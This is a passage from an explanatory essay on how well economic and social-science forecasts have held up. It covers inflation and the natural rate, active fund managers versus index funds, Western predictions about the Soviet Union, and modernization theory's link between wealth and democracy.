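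Blanchard also questions whether monetary policy leaves the natural rate unchanged. Several years after 22 recessions that central banks deliberately caused to reduce inflation, unemployment was on average one to three percentage points higher than before, perhaps because people who are out of work for a long time become harder to employ. But most of these recessions happened in the early 1980s, so something else at that time could be responsible. Blanchard recommends keeping the natural rate as the default assumption while giving some weight to the alternatives. Hall and Sargent consider the Phillips curve nearly useless for explaining inflation, but they think Friedman's claim about the long run has held up well.

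### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In March 2021 Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief package, on top of about $3 trillion the year before. Summers and Blanchard feared the package would cause inflation. Optimists replied that the Phillips curve was flat and people still expected low inflation, but within fifteen months inflation was above 9%.

The pessimists were right about inflation but mostly wrong about how it would arise. They had expected a shortage of workers to push up wages and then prices. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2025) estimate that most of the surge came from price increases that wages did not explain, as food, energy and goods in short supply, such as cars, became more expensive. The relief package may still have contributed, because families with more money to spend helped create the shortages.

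In June 2022 Summers said that controlling inflation would take five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%. In each case, the yearly excess over 5% adds up to five percentage points, so he was using the Friedman-Phelps equation with a natural rate of 5%. A year later inflation had fallen to 3%, and unemployment was 3.6%, the same as when he spoke.

Summers expected high inflation to persist unless unemployment rose. His forecast failed because most of the price increases had temporary causes and people's long-term inflation expectations had hardly moved, so inflation fell when energy became cheaper and factories caught up with their orders. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, vacancies per unemployed worker had risen from less than 1.0 in April 2021 to a record 1.9 a year later. The labour market then cooled in an unusual way, with employers withdrawing many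 vacancies but dismissing few workers. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, had argued in the summer of 2022 that this could happen, while Summers and Blanchard had thought it very unlikely.

Unemployment still appears to affect inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard find that a tight labour market affects inflation more slowly than a jump in oil prices but for longer, and they conclude that controlling inflation ultimately requires a better balance between labour demand and supply. The episode mainly counts against the auxiliary assumption that people expect last year's inflation to continue. That assumption worked well in the 1970s and badly after 2008, and forecasters cannot tell from the theory itself which kind of period they are in.

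### Friedman's warnings in the 1980s

Friedman did worse when he forecast inflation from the money supply. In 1983, after a year of very fast money growth, he warned of another recession with rising inflation. Neither came, and consumer prices rose by about 4% in 1984 and by 2% in 1986.

His forecast depended on velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. As a matter of arithmetic,

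money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

From the end of 1982 to the end of 1986, the supply of cash and checking deposits grew by about 11% a year and output by about 5%. If velocity had been steady, prices would have risen by about 6% a year, but they rose by about 3% because velocity fell by about 3% a year. Interest rates had come down and banks had begun to pay interest on checking accounts, so people had less reason to move their money elsewhere.

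Friedman had stated this assumption openly in a footnote to the 1968 address, where he wrote that people's demand for money was very stable, and that this was partly a judgment from evidence and not a result of theory. The evidence came from decades when banks could not pay interest on checking accounts. Another monetarist, William Barnett, correctly forecast that inflation would not take off, as the economist Scott Sumner points out in *1946*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion. Barnett weighted each kind of deposit by how useful it was for making payments, and his measure showed no explosion of money. Both he and Friedman believed that money drives inflation, but they made opposite forecasts because they measured money differently.

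## Efficient markets and the failure of fund managers to beat the index

Friedman's forecasts failed in the 1980s because people changed how they held their money. Economists of his generation also began to predict that most professional fund managers would do worse than a stock index, and that forecast has held up far better. A stock index such as the S&P 500 tracks the combined value of a list of companies. An index (or passive) fund buys shares in every company on the list, while an active fund pays a manager to choose which shares to buy. In *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973), the economist Burton Malkiel wrote that a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at the financial pages could pick shares as well as the experts.

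Economists support this forecast with an accounting argument, which needs almost no theory of how investors behave, and with the efficient-market hypothesis, a theory of how prices form.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, defined a passive investor as someone who holds every share in a market in proportion to its value, and called everyone else active. Passive investors earn the market return before costs. The market return is also the weighted average of what passive and active investors earn, so if the market returns 8%, active investors as a group must earn 8% before costs too. One active investor can beat the market only if another earns less than the market return.

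Active investors pay more than index funds for research and trading. If the market returns 8% a year before costs, and costs are 1% for active investors and 0.1% for an index fund, the average active dollar earns 7.0% and the average passive dollar 7.9%, however skilled the investors are. Over twenty years, $10,000 grows to about $38,700 at 7.0% and $45,800 at 7.9%.

But it holds for the average dollar, not the average fund. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that 82.5% of US funds holding a broad mix of big companies lagged the S&P 500 in 2025. Yet the average dollar in those funds earned 19.7%, compared with 18% for the index, because the biggest funds did unusually well.

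Sharpe's result applies to active investors as a group, including people who pick their own shares. He acknowledged that professionals could beat the index if amateurs lost enough to them. To predict that professionals will fail, economists need a further reason to think professionals can't reliably win at other investors' expense.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices already reflect the available information. When a drug company announces a successful trial, traders bid up its shares within minutes, and a manager who reads the news that evening has missed the gain. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis by the information that prices reflect:

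- In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices, so nobody can profit from studying price charts.
- In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including company accounts and news.
- In the strong form, they reflect private information as well, so even a company's directors could not profit from what they know.

Fund managers work mostly with public information, so the forecast that they will fail to beat the index depends on the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, not the strong form, which few economists believe.

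Testing any form of the efficient market hypothesis requires a further assumption about risk. Investors expect a higher return for holding riskier shares, so a fund that buys them may beat the index without any skill. Researchers therefore compare each fund with a passive portfolio of similar risk and call the difference in return alpha. If alpha is not zero, the manager may have skill or the researcher may have measured risk badly.

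### Studies of luck and skill

Evidence that professionals generally fail to beat the market predates the efficient-market hypothesis. Alfred Cowles concluded in 1933 that the best forecasters' records were probably due to chance. In 1968 Michael Jensen examined 115 US funds from 1945 to 1964 and found that they earned about 1.1% a year less than expected for their level of risk. Before expenses, the shortfall was about 0.4% a year.

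Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied US stock funds from 1984 to 2006, about 1,300 at a time. They weighted the funds by size and found an alpha between −0.18% and +0.13% a year before expenses and between −1.13% and −0.81% after expenses, depending on how they adjusted for risk. As a group, the funds roughly matched the market before expenses and trailed it once expenses were deducted.

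Some fund managers might still have been skilled. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one would do so ten years in a row, and his record would look like skill. Fama and French estimated how many such records luck would produce. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns to create a set of hypothetical funds whose managers had no skill, then built 10,000 random histories by drawing months from those returns. After expenses, there was little evidence that the real funds had more star records than luck alone would produce. Before expenses, both very good and very bad records were more common than luck would explain. Fama and French estimated that fewer than 16% of managers could add more than 1.25% a year before expenses.

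Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that this test was too weak to detect skill reliably. Its random draws left some young funds with only a few months of data, which produced extreme results and made luck seem to explain more than it did. An earlier test by Robert Kosowski and colleagues often detected skill where there was none. With the errors corrected, the evidence lies between the two studies. Some managers probably beat the index after costs, but an investor has to identify them in advance to benefit.

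Past returns are not much help in picking funds that will beat the index. In a 1997 study of 1,892 US funds from 1962 to 1993, Mark Carhart ranked the funds each year by their latest returns. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about eight percentage points in the following year. The kinds of shares they held explained 4.6 points of the gap, largely because the winners owned shares that had recently risen and kept rising for a while. Expenses and trading costs explained another 1.7 points. Most of the rest came from the worst funds continuing to do badly. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

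### The scorecards

Two companies regularly count how many active funds beat a passive benchmark. S&P Dow Jones Indices compares funds with an index in its *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025). The research firm Morningstar compares them with the average index fund of the same type after fees, which is fairer because nobody can buy an index without paying something. Its *US Active/Passive Barometer Year-End 2025* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) gives results for twenty types of fund. The table shows the share of funds sold in the United States that beat their benchmark.

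| Type of fund | Source and end date | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US companies | S&P, June 2025 | 27% | 14% | 9% |
| Large US companies, broad mix | Morningstar, December 2025 | 32% | 8% | 6% |
| Small fast-growing US companies | Morningstar, December 2025 | 39% | 37% | 20% |
| Emerging markets | Morningstar, December 2025 | 64% | 29% | 32% |
| Core US bonds | Morningstar, December 2025 | 55% | 42% | 17% |

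The latest figures are slightly better for managers. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of large-company funds lagged the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) finds that just over 40% of active funds of all types beat comparable passive funds over the year to June 2026, and 25% did so over ten years. Among funds that invest in large US companies, the ten-year figure was 13%.

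Fund managers are less likely to beat the index over long periods because costs recur every year while luck tends to average out. A fund that lags the index by an average of 1% a year, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, has a 42% chance of beating it in any one year but only a 19% chance of being ahead after twenty.

Funds that close also lower the long-run figures, because both companies start with every fund that existed at the beginning of the period and count any that later closed or merged as failures. Of 758 large-company funds in mid-2005, 263 survived for twenty years and 68 of those beat the S&P 500, which is 9% of the original funds and 26% of the survivors. This rule counts a fund as a failure even if it was ahead when it closed, but leaving out closed funds would make the industry's record look better than it was, since poor returns are a common reason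 for closing.

Comparing returns on the average dollar invested avoids the problem, because Morningstar includes a closed fund's returns up to the day it closed. Over the twenty years to 2025, the average dollar in its broad large-company group earned 10.9% a year in passive funds and 9.6% in active funds. Costs may not explain the whole gap. Sharpe noted that funds that hold some cash fall well behind when share prices rise, and prices rose for most of this period.

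S&P Dow Jones Indices has a commercial interest in these results, since it licenses its indexes to index funds and earns more when investors leave active managers. Morningstar sells indexes too, though it is better known for rating active funds. But Cowles and Jensen reached similar conclusions before index funds existed.

### Why skilled managers might not show up in returns

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly to collect. If they did, nobody could earn anything from research, so people would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect its findings. Enough mispricing must therefore remain to cover the cost of finding it. This rules out perfect efficiency, but it gives an ordinary investor little reason to hire a manager, since the gains from research may only just cover its cost.

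Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that even highly skilled managers may earn their investors nothing extra. A manager might, for example, have enough good ideas to make $10 million a year more than the market, and charge a 1% fee. With $100 million to invest, she beats the index by 10% before the fee, so investors give her more money. But she doesn't have more good ideas to invest it in, so once the fund reaches $1 billion, the same $10 million is only 1%, and her fee takes all of it. Her investors now get the index return, although she is as skilled as before.

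If Berk and Green are right, researchers should measure skill in dollars rather than percentage returns. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen did so in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, and found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the market and that differences between funds lasted up to ten years. This is closer to Fama and French's result than it sounds, because $3.2 million is about 0.5% a year for a fund of $648 million, the average size in Fama and French's data. Berk and Green's model implies that customers should roughly match the index after fees, but Fama and French found that they fell behind by about 1%. Skill absorbed by fees may explain part of the record, but customers still appear to have overpaid.

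### Where the arithmetic and the record are weaker

Sharpe assumed in a footnote that passive investors buy before the period begins and do not sell until it is over. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that passive investors have to trade in the meantime, because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers revise their lists. When a company joins the S&P 500, for example, index funds must buy its shares, and active investors who already own some can sell at a good price. Active managers can therefore earn something at passive investors' expense and be worth a positive fee as a group. Pedersen, a professor and a principal at an investment firm, is right that Sharpe's equality is not exact. But the amount active managers can earn this way depends on how much passive investors have to trade, and for US stock funds it has not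 been enough to cover the cost of active management.

Active managers have done better outside shares in large US companies. Morningstar puts the success rate over the ten years to June 2026 at 45% for bond funds and 43% for real estate funds. In several of these groups, the average dollar in active funds earned more than the average dollar in passive funds over the ten years to December 2025. The difference was 0.4 percentage points a year in core bonds and 1.1 percentage points a year in global real estate.

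This is consistent with Sharpe's arithmetic, because the funds are only some of the investors in those markets and often hold securities outside the index. Morningstar notes that active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers, so part of their extra return is payment for risk. Results also depend on the benchmark and the period. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports, using S&P's figures, that at least 71.7% of funds lagged their benchmarks over twenty years in every bond category with enough data.

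### How much this confirms about markets

By 1968 Cowles and Jensen had found that managers did badly, so anyone who extrapolated from that record would have made the same forecast. Sharpe's arithmetic added a reason to expect that better training and faster computers would not help managers as a group. By the 1970s professionals dominated the market, so there were fewer amateurs to profit from, and a manager who improved was mostly competing with others who had also improved.

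The arithmetic also implies that cheap funds should do better than expensive ones, and they do. Morningstar finds that 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds outperformed passive funds over the last ten years, against 20% of the most expensive fifth. The forecast has been most accurate for funds that invest in large US companies. These funds hold much the same shares as the index, so costs account for much of the difference in returns. Sharpe could make his forecast without guessing how people would respond to events, which Ehrlich and Hagen had to do.

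The same record gives less support to the efficient-market hypothesis. If public information regularly revealed large pricing errors, thousands of well-paid managers should have been able to profit from them after costs, and few have. This is good evidence that such errors are hard to exploit, but not that prices are right.

In 1981 Robert Shiller compared a century of US share prices with the dividends that companies later paid, and found that prices had moved five to thirteen times as much as news about dividends could explain. Defenders of efficient markets reply that investors demand a higher return at some times than at others, which would also move prices. In December 1996 Shiller told the Federal Reserve that share prices were too high. The S&P 500 doubled by March 2000, then lost almost half its value. A fund manager who agreed with Shiller and sold in 1996 would have trailed the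 index for years, and many customers would have left before the crash.

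## The Soviet collapse and the experts who missed it

Shiller could tell that share prices were too high but not when they would fall. Western experts on the Soviet Union had a similar problem. By the mid-1960s economists knew that Soviet growth was slowing, and by about 1980 many of them thought the whole system was in trouble, but almost none expected the country to break up in 1991.

### What the main theories implied

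Many political scientists of the 1950s called the Soviet Union totalitarian, meaning that a single party controlled the police, the army, the newspapers and the economy, so opponents could not organize. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski set out this theory in 1956. Hitler and Mussolini had fallen only when they were losing a war, and the theory gave little reason to expect such a government to fall in peacetime.

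In the 1960s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen thought capitalist and communist countries were converging, as Western governments did more planning and communist ones made more use of prices. Some political scientists at the time expected engineers and managers to gain influence in the Communist Party and gradually reform it. Tinbergen and these political scientists disagreed with the theorists of totalitarianism on most other points, but they too expected the Soviet Union to last.

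Economists went further and expected it to catch up with the United States. They often describe a country's output with the equation

output = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is how efficiently the country uses them, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The economist Brad DeLong, in a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes and attacks on Econlib, reconstructs the argument. Central planning made *A* lower in the Soviet Union than in the United States, but economists saw no strong tendency for the gap to widen. Meanwhile the Soviet government could hold down consumption and invest more, so *K* would grow faster.

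### Samuelson's moving date

In the late 1950s this argument fit the trend. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned in 1959 that Soviet industry might keep growing by 8 or 9% a year, and Khrushchev promised to overtake America in output per person by 1970.

Paul Samuelson forecast in his best-selling economics textbook that Soviet output would overtake American output. Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) describes a graph in the 1961 edition in which American output started at twice the Soviet level but grew more slowly. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), Samuelson expected the Soviet Union to move ahead between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition he had changed the dates to between 2002 and 2012, without acknowledging the earlier ones. The earliest date was 23 years away in 1961 and still 22 years away in 1980.

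*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) found that other authors made the same mistake. For two decades, the textbooks reported that the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one while leaving the ratio between the two unchanged, which is contradictory. To double its relative size by 1984, the Soviet economy had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster than the American one, or about 1.9 points to do so by 1997. At those rates, it would have reached between 73 and 89% of American output by 1980, so a reader who compared editions could have seen that the forecast was failing. Levy and Peart partly blame the mistake on an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient, which let textbook writers ignore how its institutions worked.

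In 1989 the textbook still said that the Soviet Union had proved that a command economy "can function and even thrive", a line that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*

### What the CIA reported

After 1991 many people accused the CIA of making the same mistake. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the agency had overestimated the Soviet economy threefold and kept reporting that the economy was "soaring". *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) checked these charges against the agency's reports.

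In a 1970 study, the CIA estimated that Soviet output was 48% of American output in 1961 and 51% in 1969. In a 1984 study, using a slightly different series, it estimated 58% for 1975 and 55% for the early 1980s. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that the ratio peaked at about 45%, around 1975, so the CIA's estimates were probably about a quarter too high. If Moynihan were right, the true figure for 1975 would have been about 19%, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the Soviet armed forces. No single figure is correct, because the ratio depends on whether output is valued at Soviet or American prices, and the CIA averaged the two results.

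The agency also reported the slowdown early. In January 1964 it told the press that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. At first it blamed military spending, but by 1970 its analysts had rejected that explanation, because the military's share of output had fallen since the early 1950s while investment's share had risen.

Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading academic in the field, had been fairly optimistic in 1961 because the Soviet government could invest as much as it liked. He soon changed his mind. In the equation above,

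output growth = growth of *A* + α × growth of *K* + (1 − α) × growth of *L*

Suppose α is 0.4, the number of workers grows by 1% a year, and the government wants output to grow by 5% a year. The CIA estimated that *A* grew by 2.8% a year in the late 1950s. At that rate, capital would have to grow by 4% a year. The CIA's estimate for the early 1960s was 0.6%, which would require capital to grow by 9.5% a year. Investment would then have to grow much faster than income, and its share of income would double from 25% to 50% in about 17 years. The increase would have to come out of the shares going to household consumption and the military. The CIA estimated that *A* was falling by the early 1970s.

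Bergson and his colleagues therefore kept the growth theory and dropped the auxiliary assumption that Soviet efficiency would keep improving. They thought Soviet factories had already copied the easiest Western technology to copy, and that planners could manage steel production but not a modern economy with millions of products. In 1977 the CIA forecast growth of 2 to 3.5% a year for the 1980s, which was slightly too high for the first half of the decade.

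In *The CIA Vindicated*, published in The National Interest, Berkowitz and Richelson (1995) go further and argue that the agency predicted the collapse. They quote an intelligence estimate from the mid-1980s that traced most of the country's problems to a repressive political system and called the prospects for Gorbachev's strategy over the next five years "mixed at best". But the same passage, though accurate about these problems, included a forecast that the regime would be grappling with them "well beyond" the 1980s, which assumed that it would survive.

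That assumption was reasonable, because many stable countries grow no faster than 2% a year, though that is slow for a country trying to catch up. *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2011) quotes the political scientist Peter Rutland saying that chronic ailments "are not necessarily fatal", and the economist Anders Åslund saying that the situation from 1985 to 1987 "was not at all dramatic". International relations theorists did no better than economists, though the scholar Michael Cox blames poor information more than poor theory, according to *Understanding the End of the Cold War*, from International Affairs at LSE.

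### The argument that planning could not work

Two Austrian economists had explained decades earlier why a planned economy would perform badly. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that if the state owns all the machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between copper and aluminium for a power line then cannot tell which is cheaper, because he does not know what other factories could have made with the copper.

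Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that the information needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and firms everywhere use less of it, without needing to know about the mine. A planning office would have to find out about the mine, work out which firms could most easily switch to another material, and order them to do so. The Polish economist Oskar Lange had replied to Mises that planners could imitate a market by raising the official price of anything in short supply. The Soviet government never ran its economy that way, so its record does not test Lange's proposal.

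Mises had claimed that rational economic calculation under socialism was impossible. The Soviet Union nevertheless industrialized within a generation and put the first satellite into orbit, so the claim was too strong if it meant that planners could not achieve rapid growth. It is easier to defend if it means that planning works less well as an economy becomes more complex. Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, made a forecast along these lines in 1962, when Soviet growth still looked impressive. He wrote that the lack of markets clashed with a modern economy's complexity and its need for initiative, and that "the wheel is set for another turn." The slowdown of the following decades fits his argument well.

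Inefficiency alone does not bring down a government. North Korea and Cuba kept their planned economies through much worse poverty, and the Chinese Communist Party introduced markets and stayed in power. The Austrian argument helps explain why Soviet leaders wanted reform in the 1980s, but it can't be used to predict whether they would survive it. Three American analysts came closer in 1966, when they wrote that even modest reforms might take the Soviets "well beyond the dimensions anticipated by those who have unleashed the forces of change."

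### People who expected a breakdown

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik made the boldest forecast about timing. His essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, published in the West in 1970, predicted that a long war with China would begin between 1975 and 1980 and exhaust the state, and that the Baltic countries, the Caucasus and Ukraine would then break away. The republics did leave, but without a war against China and seven years after the date in his title, which he had chosen as a reference to George Orwell.

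In *The Final Fall* (1976), Emmanuel Todd, a French historian in his twenties, used Soviet health statistics to predict that the Soviet system would collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. It collapsed fifteen years later. Todd saw that infant mortality had begun to rise, which is very unusual in an industrial country at peace, and that the government had then stopped publishing the figures. The American demographer Murray Feshbach and his colleague Christopher Davis later estimated that infant mortality had risen by more than 50% during the 1970s. Demographers have since attributed part of that increase to better recording of deaths in Central Asia. The figures were good evidence that the state was failing its citizens, but Todd needed a further argument to conclude that the regime would end.

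Moynihan relied on Feshbach's findings in a 1979 magazine article, where he wrote that the Soviet Union might "blow up". In January 1980 he told the Senate that the break-up of the Soviet empire might be the defining event of the decade. He deserves credit for that, but Trachtenberg points out that his economic figures were much like the CIA's, and that he also expected a declining Soviet Union to become more aggressive and perhaps seize the oil fields of the Persian Gulf. Instead, Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989 and stayed in their barracks while the governments of Eastern Europe fell.

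The sociologist Randall Collins had the most explicit general theory. In *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986), an essay first drafted around 1980, he measured a state's power by whether its borders expand or shrink over long periods. An empire that has conquered too much territory has to defend long borders against many enemies, which it eventually cannot afford to do. Collins was right that overextension would weaken the Soviet Union. But he thought such patterns take at least fifty years to unfold and that border changes almost always involve wars. The Soviet Union dissolved five years after the essay appeared, mostly without fighting. In *re: collapse* (1995), a message to fellow sociologists, Sanderson accepts that Collins predicted the collapse but suspects that luck may have played a part.

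The British journalist Bernard Levin described the process better than any of the experts. In 1977 he predicted that officials who had privately stopped believing in the system would rise to the top, recognize one another, and change it from within. Gorbachev and his future foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, confided their doubts to each other in December 1984. Levin had no theory that could have produced a date, and he suggested 14 July 1989 only because it was the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille.

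People had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, and most of those who got it wrong have been forgotten. A few close guesses are therefore weak evidence that the people who made them had the right theory.

### Kuran on why revolutions surprise people

The economist Timur Kuran offered a reason why nobody could have done much better. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, published before the Berlin Wall fell, Kuran (1989) noted that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions had all surprised even their own leaders. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see the great explosion in Russia. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure sixteen months before he fled.

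Kuran argued that people who hate their government usually hide it. Speaking out is less dangerous when more people do it, while pretending to be loyal is always uncomfortable. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before he will join them. Someone who comes to hate the government more has a lower threshold, but he behaves exactly as before until the protest reaches it, so the police, the opposition and his neighbors still think he is loyal.

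The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown that whether a protest spreads can depend on a single person's threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) uses a crowd of 100, but ten people are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first will protest alone, the second will join once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each protester brings in the next until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person protests and nobody joins. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so even an opinion poll that measured average discontent perfectly would hardly distinguish the two groups.

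In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied his account to Eastern Europe in 1989, and it fits well. Gorbachev had allowed open criticism at home and signaled that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments. Both changes made protest less dangerous. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the police did not shoot, and within a month the marches had grown to several hundred thousand.

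It fits the Soviet Union itself less well. In March 1991, 70% of Ukrainian voters supported staying in a reformed union. In December, after a failed coup in Moscow, more than 90% voted for independence. Both ballots were secret, so voters had little need to hide their views, and many must have changed their minds. Individual leaders mattered too. The National Interest's *The Modernizing Imperative* suggests that Yuri Andropov, who died in 1984 after fifteen months in power, might have put off the collapse by a decade or so if he had been healthy.

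### Can a theory time a collapse?

If Kuran is right, predicting when a revolution will happen requires knowing how people's thresholds are distributed. People have strong reasons to conceal their thresholds, and they may not know them until the moment comes. Better theories of economic decline would not solve this problem, because they explain why people are discontented but not when they will act.

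Granovetter's example exaggerates the difficulty because everyone in it acts exactly at his threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person some chance of joining early or holding back. In one version of their model, someone in a crowd of 100 who is waiting for two others to join has a 45% chance of joining when only one has. One missing person is then much less likely to stop a protest, and the outcome depends more on how strongly the group as a whole wants change. They found this effect stronger in larger groups. A forecaster might therefore be able to judge that a country is prone to sudden upheaval, even if he cannot predict the month or year.

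Thresholds also depend on things outsiders can observe, such as whether the police shoot at demonstrators. Kuran cites Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform, and Kuran found that the French king and the Shah had both relaxed their repression before they fell. This supports the conditional forecast that a widely hated government may lose control very quickly if it stops punishing dissent. In 1979 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, thought a new Soviet leadership might turn to more radical policies by the mid-1980s, and it did. A reader who combined his forecast with Tocqueville's observation could have seen the danger. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who questioned experts during the 1980s, found that hardly any had expected a reformer like Gorbachev, although most could explain him afterwards.

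## Modernization, secularization and the end of history

In the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that liberal democracy might have no serious rival left. He drew partly on modernization theory, the view that industry, cities and schools push all societies along much the same path. Social scientists had already used it to forecast that countries would become more democratic and less religious as they grew rich.

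### Lipset's comparison of rich and poor countries

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset divided countries into more and less democratic groups and compared their wealth, industrialization, urbanization and education. The more democratic group was ahead on every measure. In Europe and the English-speaking countries, average income per person was $695 a year in the stable democracies and $308 in the rest. The stable democracies had one motor vehicle for every 17 people, compared with one for every 143 in the rest. Latin America showed the same pattern at lower incomes.

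Lipset thought that wealth made political conflict less intense, because workers with secure incomes can wait for gradual reform and a large middle class votes for moderate parties. A ruling group also has less to lose from an election defeat if its members will still be comfortable out of office. Surveys in several countries showed that educated people were more tolerant of opposition.

Lipset wrote that a richer nation was more likely to "sustain" democracy, but he warned that his data did not justify the "optimistic liberal's hope" that growth would necessarily spread it. Many later readers ignored the warning. He called the outlook for democracy in Asia and Africa bleak, and thought Israel, Japan, Lebanon, the Philippines and Turkey had the best chances there. Israel and Japan stayed democratic, but Turkey's army seized power in 1960, the Philippine president declared martial law in 1972,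 and civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975. He was broadly right about Africa for the next thirty years. He left out India, which was much poorer than his theory seemed to require but held competitive elections for decades, apart from a period of emergency rule in the 1970s.

### Creating democracy or keeping it

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out two possible reasons why rich countries are mostly democratic. Growth may bring down dictatorships. Or dictatorships may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war or the dictator's death, and the democracies that replace them may survive only in rich countries. Suppose that 2% of dictatorships fall each year in rich and poor countries alike, while 6% of poor democracies and no rich ones collapse. In the long run, a quarter of the poor countries and all the rich ones will be democracies, even though wealth did not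 cause any of them to become democratic.

They checked this against 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. The table shows how often each kind of government fell in an average year. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

| Income per person | Dictatorships that fell | Democracies that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
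| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Wealth clearly protected democracies. As far as Przeworski and Limongi could tell, none had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055.

They thought wealth did little to end dictatorships, because they could not predict from a country's income when its dictatorship would fall. Brazil and Portugal became democratic at about the income the theory suggested, but Spain and Taiwan took many years longer, and Singapore's government was still in place. Even the cases that fit the theory might be coincidences. Taiwan's dictatorship fell by 1995, but a dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year, for reasons unrelated to growth, would have about an even chance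 of falling between 1961 and 1995.

Their figures support the theory better than this conclusion suggests. Dictatorships with incomes just below $6,000 fell about ten times as often as those below $1,000, and the apparent decline in that rate above $6,000 depends on only three transitions. Boix and Stokes (2003) also objected in *Endogenous democratization* that many rich countries had become democratic before 1950, so starting the count in that year leaves out the cases in which growth may have mattered most.

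### Comparing each country with its own past

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in their histories may have caused both differences. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, therefore asked whether a country like Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. In simplified form, they estimated

democracy = *γ* × log of income + country effect + year effect

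The country effect captures anything that permanently sets a country apart, and the year effect captures changes that happen everywhere at once. The number *γ* measures how much income and democracy still move together after both effects are removed.

They scored democracy from 0 to 1. In the 1990s, a country with twice the income of another scored about 0.13 higher. Within countries, a doubling of income between 1970 and 1995 went with a rise of only about 0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also found no link over the twentieth century, although they had data that far back for only 37 countries. They did find a link over 500 years, and suggested that events such as European colonization had set some societies on a path to both wealth and democracy and others on a path to neither.

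An average effect of zero may hide effects in opposite directions. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) found in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* that higher income was associated with more democracy in countries that had never been colonies, and with less in former colonies. The method can also remove the variation needed to detect an effect. Income differences between countries change slowly, so the country effects absorb most of them, and the year effects absorb any worldwide rise in wealth and democracy. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that this approach was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong effect.

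Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, used the same kind of country and year effects on data going back to the early nineteenth century, when almost no country was democratic. He found that higher income made countries more likely to become democracies and to remain so. He also answered the argument about early history. Most countries that were rich in 1850 were still rich in 2000, but a country's level of democracy in 1850 barely predicts its level in 2000. If early institutions shaped both, they took much longer to affect politics than wealth.

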